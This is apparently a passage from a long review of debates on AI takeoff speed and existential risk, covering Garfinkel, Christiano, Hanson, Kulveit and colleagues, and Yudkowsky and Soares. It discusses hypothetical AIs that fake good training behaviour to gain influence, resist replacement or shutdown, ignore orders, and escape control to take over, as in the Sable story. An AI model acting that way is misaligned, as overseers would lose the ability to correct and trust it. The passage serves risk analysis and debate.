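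Even worries that seem to assume gradual progress can indirectly involve a sudden jump. One forum reader observed that an arms race makes most sense if the competitors expect sudden progress to reward whoever gets there first. That expectation could lead them to race and cut corners on safety, whether or not the jump came.

### Sudden emergence and an explosive aftermath

Garfinkel's most useful contribution, in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020), was to separate two events that people usually discussed together, a "sudden emergence" and an "explosive aftermath". In a sudden emergence, AI that has had rather little effect on the world is quickly followed by a system with roughly the full range of a person's abilities. In an explosive aftermath, AI that has reached that level soon becomes far more capable. Bostrom argues at length for an explosive aftermath in *Superintelligence*,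 but Garfinkel could not remember anything in the book that weighed a sudden emergence against a gradual one.

A sudden arrival at human-level AI and explosive improvement afterward can each happen without the other. AI could match people suddenly and then improve slowly because further research was very hard. It could also take decades to reach human level and then improve explosively once machines had replaced the limited supply of human researchers.

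If AI improves gradually, it is unclear when it reaches human level. Suppose AI systems learn to do a few more human tasks each year. By the time one system can do the last of these tasks, it is probably far better than people at most of the others, and many earlier systems have already surpassed people in some fields. Bostrom's takeoff begins when a machine reaches the general ability of an ordinary adult, but in this scenario no machine would ever be at roughly that level in everything.

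In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel put the chance of a very large sudden jump below 10%. He gave at least a one-in-three chance that economic and technological change would eventually become radically faster. If that happened, he put the chance that the shift would take two years or less below 5%. He stressed that these were rough guesses.

Garfinkel also thought that anyone who expected AI to make human labour irrelevant within about ten years had to expect some discontinuity. This now looks doubtful, because METR's time horizons have since risen steeply without a jump that AI Impacts would have counted as a discontinuity. Progress can be fast enough for a short timeline and still be smooth.

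Lempel asked whether narrow AI systems might trigger an intelligence explosion if their skills included programming AI. Garfinkel answered that applied science involves many different tasks. The staff of a chip company, for example, design circuits, build factories and buy materials. AI would take over such tasks gradually, he said, with no particular year in which science became automated. *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* (2020) criticises Garfinkel for answering a question about programming AI with a broad answer about science.

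Both had a point. Coding was one of the first parts of AI research to be automated on a large scale, but people still guide much of it, so the change looks more like Garfinkel's bit-by-bit automation than a sudden explosion.

*A long reply* also objects that several of the arguments Garfinkel attacked do not appear in *Superintelligence* or in Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate. This objection is harder to apply to his criticism of sudden emergence, because he had said it was a background assumption that few people had defended in detail.

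### How developers choose goals and designs

Garfinkel's other two objections concern orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Orthogonality is Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. Garfinkel accepted this claim but rejected a picture that often came with it, in which very intelligent AI will arrive on some date and researchers must work out how to give it good goals before then.

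In practice, he argued, developers shape a system's goals and abilities together. Suppose someone trains a cleaning robot and rewards it only for removing dust. It will rip open cushions to get at the dust inside and throw away dusty valuables. Nobody would want such a robot, and its developers would see the problem long before it became superintelligent. To build a robot people would use, they would first have to find a better way to tell it what they want. Progress in useful AI would then require progress in alignment.

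The weakness of this argument is that a product can be good enough to sell and still have dangerous goals. Garfinkel discussed an AI that plans cities. Its plans might look sensible to everyone who checked them even if its goals differed slightly from a good planner's, and the harm might be much harder to see than a torn cushion. Lempel made the related point that a system may need less alignment to work well 99% of the time than it needs to be safe. Garfinkel also allowed that a reckless or malicious person might finish building a system that any sensible developer would abandon.

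Instrumental convergence is the claim that most final goals give an AI reason to gain power and resources and to avoid being switched off. People often concluded from this that a powerful AI would probably do these things. Garfinkel answered that what is true of most possible designs is a poor guide to what engineers will build. An aeroplane with ten windows has 1,024 combinations of open and closed windows, and all but one leave at least one window open. Aeroplanes still fly with their windows shut, because engineers choose the one combination that works.

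Engineers can't see an AI's goals nearly as easily as they can see an open window, however. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, had recently described how training might produce a system with a goal of its own, a possibility they called mesa-optimisation. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people developed other desires and now use contraception. Similarly, an AI might acquire a goal that leads to good behaviour in training but to very different behaviour in a new situation.

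Garfinkel said he did not properly understand this idea. He suggested that training a system for longer and in more varied conditions might remove the difference, and that if progress was gradual, people should see the problem in weaker systems first. His answer to instrumental convergence therefore relies heavily on his answer about sudden jumps. He acknowledged that all his reassurances weakened as progress became less continuous.

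His critique left him thinking that an existential accident was roughly a tenth as likely as he had once believed. He compared the classic case to a mathematical proof with a doubtful assumption and some missing steps. The gaps don't show that the theorem is false, and somebody may be able to fill them. By then he worried about accidents mostly because AI systems already have safety problems, and the damage could grow as the systems become more powerful. He was happy to encourage machine-learning researchers to work on safety, but would not have urged a biologist inclined to work on pandemics to switch to AI.

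### Fast progress without a jump

Sammy Martin argued in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (2020) that the risk arguments had changed less than it seemed. He was responding to the philosopher Will MacAskill, who thought many prominent people had stopped making Bostrom's arguments and now had quite different reasons for the same conclusion. Martin thought people kept confusing whether progress would be fast with whether it would be discontinuous.

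Christiano read Bostrom and Yudkowsky as arguing that AI would improve very quickly if it became better than people at everything relevant, including AI research. He agreed with that and disputed only what would happen before then. Martin redrew Bostrom's graph of a takeoff, in which progress changes pace abruptly at human level and again at the crossover, as a curve that speeds up steadily from much earlier. Both curves are about equally steep once AI is superhuman, but Martin's rises sooner because weak AI helps a little with research and stronger AI helps more, as in Davidson's later model.

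A discontinuity requires a threshold below which an AI's attempts to improve AI soon stall, and above which each improvement leads to more. Recursive improvement doesn't imply such a threshold, so anyone who expects one has to give a separate reason.

Martin looked for such reasons in the history of technology. Guns improved through many small inventions, and early ones were worse than crossbows in several respects. Powered flight arrived abruptly, which he explained mainly by how few people were working on it. Nuclear weapons also arrived abruptly, despite enormous effort, because a chain reaction doesn't happen until several pieces are in place. AI has too much money behind it to resemble early aviation, so anyone who expects a jump has to think AI resembles nuclear weapons. Martin saw no clear reason to think so, but he regarded the question as open, because answering it requires knowing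 how general AI will work before anyone has built it.

The distinction matters for safety research because some researchers hope to use a weaker, trusted AI to supervise a slightly stronger one, and then to repeat the process. This could work in a very fast but continuous takeoff, where each new system is only a little more capable than its supervisor, but it would fail if there were a large jump. Martin also repeated Kokotajlo's scenario to show that a decisive strategic advantage was still possible without a jump. One reader suggested that a laboratory with a promising new system might use it for AI research before making any products, since its staff already knew that field. Martin agreed that a developer with a lead of several years could still take everybody by surprise.

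After Garfinkel's interview appeared, Martin extended his defence to orthogonality and instrumental convergence. He argued that both were correct as abstract claims, but that people had wrongly applied them directly to real AI systems without the extra premises needed. On this view, the field had begun with a vague but sound outline and then filled in the details, as a young science does.

Garfinkel largely agreed about those two claims. Many writers had treated them as nearly enough to establish a high risk. He didn't think either was false, but he thought they fell far short of that. He also thought the classic expectation about growth could be mistaken. Yudkowsky and Hanson had both expected growth to become much faster, and had argued about how sudden and local the change would be.

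Martin's defence is therefore weaker for suddenness. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that once AI was improving itself, progress would either fizzle out or explode, and that a gentle path between the two would need an improbably exact rate of diminishing returns. Christiano denied this claim, which was about the path itself and not just a description of a fast process that later readers took too literally.

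### Chances to intervene

Philosophers came to the subject later, and more often through newspaper articles than through forum posts. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct what they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. The argument is that the world has to pass several checkpoints before a superintelligence can threaten humanity, and people can intervene at each one, so they can prevent the disaster if they make the right decisions.

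The checkpoints include the decision to build a superintelligence, control over the energy and chips it needs, a fully automated economy, access to weapons of mass destruction, and the ability to switch the system off. The psychologist Steven Pinker emphasised the decision to build, and advised against building an all-powerful and malevolent computer. Blake Richards and others thought a superintelligence would try to preserve humanity for as long as it depended on human workers, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk from AI, though mainly from people misusing it.

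The argument is about checkpoints rather than the pace of progress, but pace affects how long people have at each checkpoint. A sudden takeoff could pass most of them in days, while a gradual one gives people time at each.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that there will be important checkpoints at which human choices can reduce the risk. Many people who fear AI agree, and the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development was an attempt to use one. The disagreement is about which checkpoints would be effective, and Swoboda and colleagues are not convinced by those that come after a superintelligence exists. By Bostrom's definition, such a system is much better than people in virtually every field, including planning and persuasion. It could make money in financial markets, influence public opinion and impersonate people, so it might get the resources it needed without anyone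 deciding to provide them.

This is a strong reply if a superintelligence appears in a world that otherwise looks like today's. It is weaker if progress has been gradual, because then banks, governments and security firms would also have very capable AI, as Drexler expected. A trading system that would ruin today's investors might have no special advantage over slightly older trading systems. Gradual progress therefore makes the late checkpoints more useful than Swoboda and colleagues suggest, if the defenders' own AI is trustworthy. But one checkpoint, an AI's dependence on human workers, protects people only until machines can do the work, and gradual automation removes it without any one moment when somebody must decide to give it up.

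Having several chances to intervene is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the chances may not be independent. If people had an independent 30% chance of stopping at each of five checkpoints, they would stop at one of them 83% of the time. But if the same commercial and military pressures decide what happens at every checkpoint, people who fail to stop at one will probably fail at the rest, and the overall chance of stopping could stay close to 30%.

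## What the proponents conceded and what they kept

By 2020, many people who worried about AI gave different reasons from those in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and their supporters might have accepted the objections, or newcomers to the field might have brought their own reasons.

In January 2019, in the discussion under *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo described how researchers' views had changed. He thought they relied less on recursive improvement as a reason to expect danger and paid more attention to what happens when developers use much more hardware. He also thought that more of them worried that training would produce unintended goals, and that a larger share expected a slow takeoff. He added that he was new to the field and might have its history wrong.

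Ngo offered three explanations for the change. The original proponents might have kept their views, while newcomers attracted by their arguments came to disagree and formed their own. Some proponents might have changed their minds significantly. Or the proponents might have stressed some of their beliefs too much, leading readers to misunderstand them, in which case only the emphasis had changed. He doubted that any one of these explained most of the change.

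Ngo thought disagreement among newcomers and changes of mind among proponents would both be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety, but a change of emphasis would not. An early advocate replied that some people change their minds in any field, so only an unusual number should count. Ngo answered that he had found more such changes than he expected, which might lower his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good".

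### Bostrom after 2014

Bostrom had less to concede on the length of a takeoff than readers often think, because he had considered a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, and a moderate one could last for years. The arguments of 2018 more seriously challenged his view that a single project might get far ahead.

Forum readers later disagreed about how much of the book depended on that expectation. One recalled only one chapter on outcomes with several competing powers, and thought many researchers had come to doubt that one project would leap ahead. Another pointed out that a machine can have a badly chosen goal, and a reason to gather resources, whether or not it has rivals. The first reader replied that the single winner mattered for the book's urgency, because if one project can take control, people get no second chance and have to solve the problem in advance. Bostrom had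 compared humanity to children playing with a bomb. The reader suggested that in a gradual version, the children would first get a series of increasingly powerful firecrackers.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), his best-known later paper on catastrophic risk, Bostrom argued that some future invention might let small groups destroy civilisation, and that preventing this could require much stronger surveillance and global governance. The argument does not depend on an AI takeoff, but Bostrom was adding a danger to those in his book and withdrew none of them, so the paper does not settle whether he had changed his position.

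### What Yudkowsky revised

Yudkowsky's early position was more definite. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his definition of foom as a local increase in capability over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The resulting system would be far more intelligent than anything else and could quickly make technological advances that would take people decades. Most of his argument was about a system that improves itself.

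In October 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero changed Yudkowsky's view of the mechanism behind foom. The program used a single neural network and four of Google's specialised AI chips, and became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. In about two years, Go programs had advanced from never seriously threatening a professional to being far better than any human player. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) concluded that gains resembling foom don't require self-improvement. He admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

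Yudkowsky wrote that reality had turned out more extreme than his own position in the debate with Hanson. But this revision weakened one of his reasons for expecting a single winner, because if ordinary research can produce such gains, rivals doing similar research might get them too. He answered that if nobody else could easily build AlphaGo Zero, the reason must be Google's chips or DeepMind's expertise.

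His clearest concession came in conversations published in late 2021. He could now imagine developers scaling a system up to somewhat above human level without recursive improvement or the other tricks he had once thought necessary. He therefore found it more plausible that AI would stay for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence before any foom. He wasn't sure the extra time would help. He later counted the growth of AI capabilities without self-improvement among the future's weird surprises.

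This moved him somewhat closer to Christiano's view of the years before a leap, but not of the leap itself. On 19 October 2021 he noted a result he considered an "iota" of evidence for Christiano. But two weeks later he discussed EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from very little play. He thought this report, if true, plainly refuted Christiano's view as applied to modern AI.

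A comment on Christiano's 2018 essay suggests that others at Yudkowsky's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had also stopped insisting on a takeoff within hours or weeks. The commenter often described the institute's position as the claim that general AI would destroy or save the world within five years of its development. That is much longer than the definition of foom allows, but five years is an upper limit, and the commenter was not speaking for Yudkowsky personally. The commenter thought the real disagreement with Christiano was about whether a system nearly as good in every strategically important way would come before general AI.

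Yudkowsky did not concede that a slow takeoff would be safer. In September 2021 he imagined language models persuading voters in a few rich countries to accept open borders and allow more housing, doubling world output over four years. That would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, but Yudkowsky thought general AI would still arrive afterwards and kill everyone. He also doubted that years of visible change would make governments act sensibly. Everyone could see Covid coming in waves, yet rich countries didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once they had enough doses for themselves.

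### Readers who moved in each direction

Christiano had already written in 2014 that he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional unless its capabilities changed very fast, so he does not count as a convert. He later raised his probability of a fast takeoff as measured by economic growth, but lowered his probability of an abrupt leap.

*Takeoff speeds* changed several readers' minds. One moved towards expecting a continuous takeoff, mainly because of the section on chimpanzees. This reader had never noticed how little evolution had selected chimpanzees for general intelligence, and had assumed that anyone who expected a slow takeoff must be underestimating how capable AI could become. Another reader nominated the essay for a review of the best posts of 2018 and wrote that it had significantly shifted many people's opinions. Grace's companion post moved one reader strongly towards continuity.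 This was apparently Rohin Shah, since the next commenter seconded "Rohin".

But one reader of Christiano's essay moved the other way. This reader already knew his views and had expected such a careful defence of them to be more convincing. Christiano replied that people who know his views should move away from them about half the time when they hear his arguments. He was relying on a rule of probability. If a reader thinks there is a chance p that an essay will turn out to be convincing, then:

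Current belief = p × belief if it convinces + (1 − p) × belief if it disappoints

Suppose a reader gives continuous progress a 50% chance and thinks the essay is equally likely to convince or disappoint them. If a convincing essay would raise their estimate to 65%, a disappointing one has to lower it to 35%, because otherwise they should have changed their estimate before reading. How many readers moved in each direction therefore depends on what they expected of Christiano as well as on how good his arguments are.

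Ngo told Yudkowsky in 2021 that he had once found the comparison between humans and chimpanzees a fairly compelling reason to expect an AI foom. After studying the details, he came to think that a sharp change in human culture had caused part of the human leap, and that nothing similar would happen when developers train AI. Yudkowsky replied that AI would have other factors that were absent in humans.

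Garfinkel's recollection is the main evidence for a wider shift. In the 2020 question session, he remembered people wondering a few years earlier whether to start a doctorate in machine learning, since general AI might arrive before they graduated. The participant who remembered things differently recalled only Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, joking that there would be time to finish one. A third person had heard the worry and suggested that it was more common in the San Francisco Bay Area than in Europe, which might explain why the other two remembered things differently.

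The participant who disagreed with Garfinkel had heard people at important organisations say in the summer of 2017 that something else had replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model". If so, the essays of 2018 recorded a change already under way. The participant said the newcomers who had shifted the balance were younger researchers with a background in machine learning. Shah corrected part of this, saying that he, Christiano and another researcher had come from other areas of computer science. He suspected that they chose machine learning because they disagreed with the approach of Yudkowsky's institute.

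At least one prominent critic, Karnofsky, wrote in September 2016 that he had come to take the risks of AI more seriously. His 2012 critique had proposed tool AI as a safer alternative. His change of mind mattered because he helped to lead Open Philanthropy, which could give large sums to work on those risks.

The record best fits a mixture of Ngo's explanations. Yudkowsky revised his view of the mechanism and, to some extent, of the time before a leap. Most defenders of continuity were newcomers or had never held the classic view. Hanson, an outside observer, had heard many people say they were less worried about foom but had new worries just as serious.

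### Christiano's two paths to losing control

*What failure looks like*, published in March 2019, describes what Christiano expected if people failed to build AI that tries to do what its operators want. He thought a catastrophe would probably not begin with a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. He noted that none of his concerns was new.

In the first half of the essay, people lose control because AI is better at pursuing goals they can measure than goals they can't. Police can measure reported crime, for example, but people want less actual crime. A powerful AI might reduce the number of reports by preventing crimes, hiding police failures, or discouraging victims from complaining. Training by trial and error favours whatever lowers the number. Companies would similarly pursue profit by manipulating customers, and investors would have advisers who made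 them believe they were influencing the world.

For a while, people could notice such problems and choose better measures. As society became more complicated, they would need AI for this work too and would have to judge that AI by measurable results. Meanwhile, people really would be getting richer, so experts could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. There might be no moment when everyone agreed that people had lost control, and Christiano called this "going out with a whimper".

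The second half of the essay is about AIs that seek influence. Training tries out many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. An AI that wants influence has a reason to score well, because people give more responsibility to systems that perform well. Its score therefore doesn't distinguish it from an AI that simply wants to do the job. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals could lead an AI to seek influence, which makes the problem more likely. But training changes systems gradually, so an AI might acquire roughly the right goals before it was sophisticated enough to fake them.

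Influence-seeking AIs could become dominant without a sudden jump. Suppose they hold 0.1% of all the influence that AIs have, and their influence grows 5% faster each month than that of other AIs. They would hold half after about 12 years, or after a little over three years if their influence grew 20% faster.

In Christiano's account, AIs seeking influence would at first mostly behave well and provide useful services. Eventually society would depend on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many automated systems failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then start a series of failures, and AIs that had cooperated to gain influence would no longer have a reason to cooperate. Christiano called this "going out with a bang". People might also lose control quietly, for example if military leaders gave an order and their automated forces ignored it.

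Christiano's scenario resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, but it involves many AIs and needs no leap in ability. The AIs' behavior changes suddenly because society has become vulnerable. The scenario also weakens the hope that gradual progress will give people useful warnings. Christiano thought that if people dealt well with small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to make them accept an expensive solution.

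Christiano still thought that the speed of takeoff mattered. If it was fast enough, he expected something closer to the classic story, with the same problems arising inside one laboratory. In the comments, Wei Dai argued that the classic story remained quite plausible, for instance if developers already had a lot of spare hardware when they found the last missing piece of general AI. Christiano thought a fast takeoff would make the basic risk worse, and he wanted people to say whether they doubted the risk itself or only the factors that might aggravate it.

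The researcher Carl Shulman complained that the essay's wording misled readers into thinking it involved no robot armies. He argued that any effective army would be robotic by that stage, so AIs that no longer served people could take people's property by force. Vox had summarised the first half as a story about human irrelevance and taken "influence" in the second half to mean skill at persuading people.

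A slow takeoff could be harder to survive in one respect. A reader of *Takeoff speeds* pointed out that in a fast takeoff, the first safe AI has to stop only the people who might build an unsafe one. In a slow takeoff, it has to compete with unsafe AIs already in use, and it may have to give up some capability to stay safe. Christiano agreed that neither case was strictly easier.

He returned to the subject in a December 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, where he compared using AI to delegating work to 100 billion employees. Once they did nearly everything, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the employees could stop anybody who tried to replace them.

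### Hanson's reply from economics

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson replied that Christiano's fear didn't fit what economists know about agents. He had earlier made a similar objection to Yudkowsky, that foom didn't fit what economists know about growth. In economics, an agent is someone paid to act for another person, the principal. If the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does, the agent may be able to keep some extra benefit, called an agency rent. An investment manager, for example, might choose funds that pay the manager a higher commission.

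Hanson thought it plausible that losses from poor control of an agent grow roughly in proportion to the value of the agent's work. Suppose an agent produces 100 units of value and the principal loses 20 through poor control, keeping 80. If a better agent produces 1,000 units and the same share is lost, the principal keeps 800. The principal would be worse off than before only if it lost more than 92% of the 1,000 units.

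Hanson knew of no research finding that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and still predict only modest losses. He gave the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage the kingdom, and suspected that the child would be better off with more capable advisers. Even if the problem turned out to be unusually severe for AI, he thought it was too early to work on it.

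Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that people can't count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI. A young king's advisers, by comparison, have to fear courts, soldiers and one another, all about as intelligent as they are.

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) looked for research on agents more intelligent than their principals. After an extensive search and talks with several specialists, they found two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. They also found that the models' results depend heavily on detailed assumptions, so a finding about one kind of contract may not apply to another.

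Christiano said, when asked, that his story did not require enormous agency rents. AIs could take ordinary rents for years and use the accumulated wealth and influence later. If a bodyguard saves part of an inflated salary, buys a gun and shoots the employer, the rent is only the excess salary.

Small rents could add up. Suppose that AIs manage all of humanity's wealth, that the total grows by 10% a year, and that the AIs gain control of 2% of the human share each year. After 34 years, people control only about half of the total but are about 13 times as rich as when they started. Hanson would be right that delegation had made them richer, and Christiano would also be right that they were losing control of the future. This result depends mainly on the assumption that the AIs can keep what they take. Competition could reduce their rents, because copying an AI is much easier than training another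 human expert.

In the comments, Hanson objected that Carlier and Davidson had overstated his claim, which was only that anyone who thinks AI is radically different from other agents has to show why. He also thought people could dismiss any theory by pointing out that its conclusions depend on its assumptions. This is a fair defence of economic models in general, but it does not supply the missing research on principals who are much less intelligent than their agents.

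Garfinkel offered Carlier and Davidson a different reason to doubt the first half of Christiano's essay. Since the Industrial Revolution, societies have relied increasingly on measures such as profit and output and have pursued them harder, but life has kept improving. However, all of this evidence comes from a period in which people did the measuring and could understand the results.

### Losing influence without a hostile AI

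In the first half of Christiano's essay, people can lose control without any AI seeking power, but only because they have failed to build AI that tries to do what its operators want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that solving this problem for each AI would not be enough. They think economies and governments serve people reasonably well because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because both depend on human work, so they can't neglect people too badly without harming themselves.

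AI could weaken both kinds of influence. Labour has received about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does most of the work, people lose the wages that let them influence the economy as customers, and strikes lose their force. Governments would depend less on taxing workers, so they could have less reason to listen to their citizens, as in some oil-rich states. Even a dictator depends on soldiers who may refuse orders out of sympathy with a crowd, and an automated army would remove that check.

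Companies and countries that kept people in charge would lose to those that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues argue that attempts to fix one part of society could also make another more fragile. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income. This replaces lost wages, but citizens now depend on payments from a government that no longer needs their taxes. They therefore need political influence more, just as they have less to bargain with.

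In a milder version of the outcome, people stay prosperous but control a shrinking part of the economy. In a more severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that people could lose control of the future even if every AI faithfully followed its operators' goals.

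*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes this last claim. If people stop earning wages but own all the capital, income still goes to the people who own it. AI would then make a few people extremely powerful without disempowering everyone. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies could also ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen and agree to prevent it. The reviewer guessed that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI was about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe involving misaligned AI.

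In the version the reviewer found more distinctive, AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. This resembles the first half of Christiano's essay. The reviewer thought this situation might not last, because millions of AIs would be working on alignment while people were losing influence. If those AIs were reasonably trustworthy, they might solve the remaining problems, and if they were sabotaging the work, the danger would come from hostile AI after all.

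This criticism is persuasive about the last few powerful people, but most people would have lost their influence long before then. Kulveit and colleagues explain how that could happen without anybody planning it. In the forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one author agreed that the paper should have said more about how it relates to an AI takeover. This author was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it might make a takeover more likely.

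The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People who expect to lose their jobs or political power may organise, strike or fight. Their expectations can have effects before the technology does, just as depositors who wrongly expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore thinks that even smooth technical progress could lead to sudden social change. This is a good reason to doubt that people would gradually lose power without resisting, though Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition and AI surveillance would weaken resistance.

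### Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025

Yudkowsky restated the case for catastrophe in September 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of his institute. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. Developers train an AI until it performs well instead of writing its goals into it, so they may get a system with strange preferences that nobody chose. A superintelligence that acted on such preferences would use the world's resources for its own purposes, and people would not survive.

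A sudden explosion in capability plays a smaller part in this argument than it did in 2008. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise the difference between the time before and after AI can kill everyone. Developers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and then have to rely on the same methods when AI is strong enough to do so. If the methods fail then, nobody gets to try again. This could be true whether AI takes a week or ten years to reach that point.

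The book's main illustration is closer to the older story. A company's AI, called Sable, escapes its developers' control and secretly works towards taking over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares offer it as one possible path and don't claim to know how events would go.

| Account | Does AI seek power? | Does it need a sudden jump in ability? | Why people can't recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Yes, usually one AI | Not strictly, but a fast rise makes one winner likely | The winner has a decisive strategic advantage |
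| Christiano, 2019, first half | Not necessarily | No | People can no longer understand or correct what AI is doing |
| Christiano, 2019, second half | Yes, many AIs | No, though behaviour may change suddenly | Society depends on AIs it can't remove |
| Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Not necessarily | No | Economies and governments no longer need people |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Yes | No, though their story has one AI pull ahead | The first serious failure kills everyone |

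The 2025 accounts lead to different policies. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence because they don't expect anyone to learn how to control it in time. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's influence, and strengthening democratic control. A perfect alignment method would remove most of the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but Kulveit and colleagues think it would not be enough.

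Gradual progress still matters to the argument about before and after because it divides the gap into smaller steps, but a safety method then has to work at every step. If a method has an independent 95% chance of working at each of ten steps, it has about a 60% chance of working at all of them. At 99% per step, the chance is about 90%. Developers can repair a method that fails at an early step if they notice the failure and stop before the AI is too powerful to correct.
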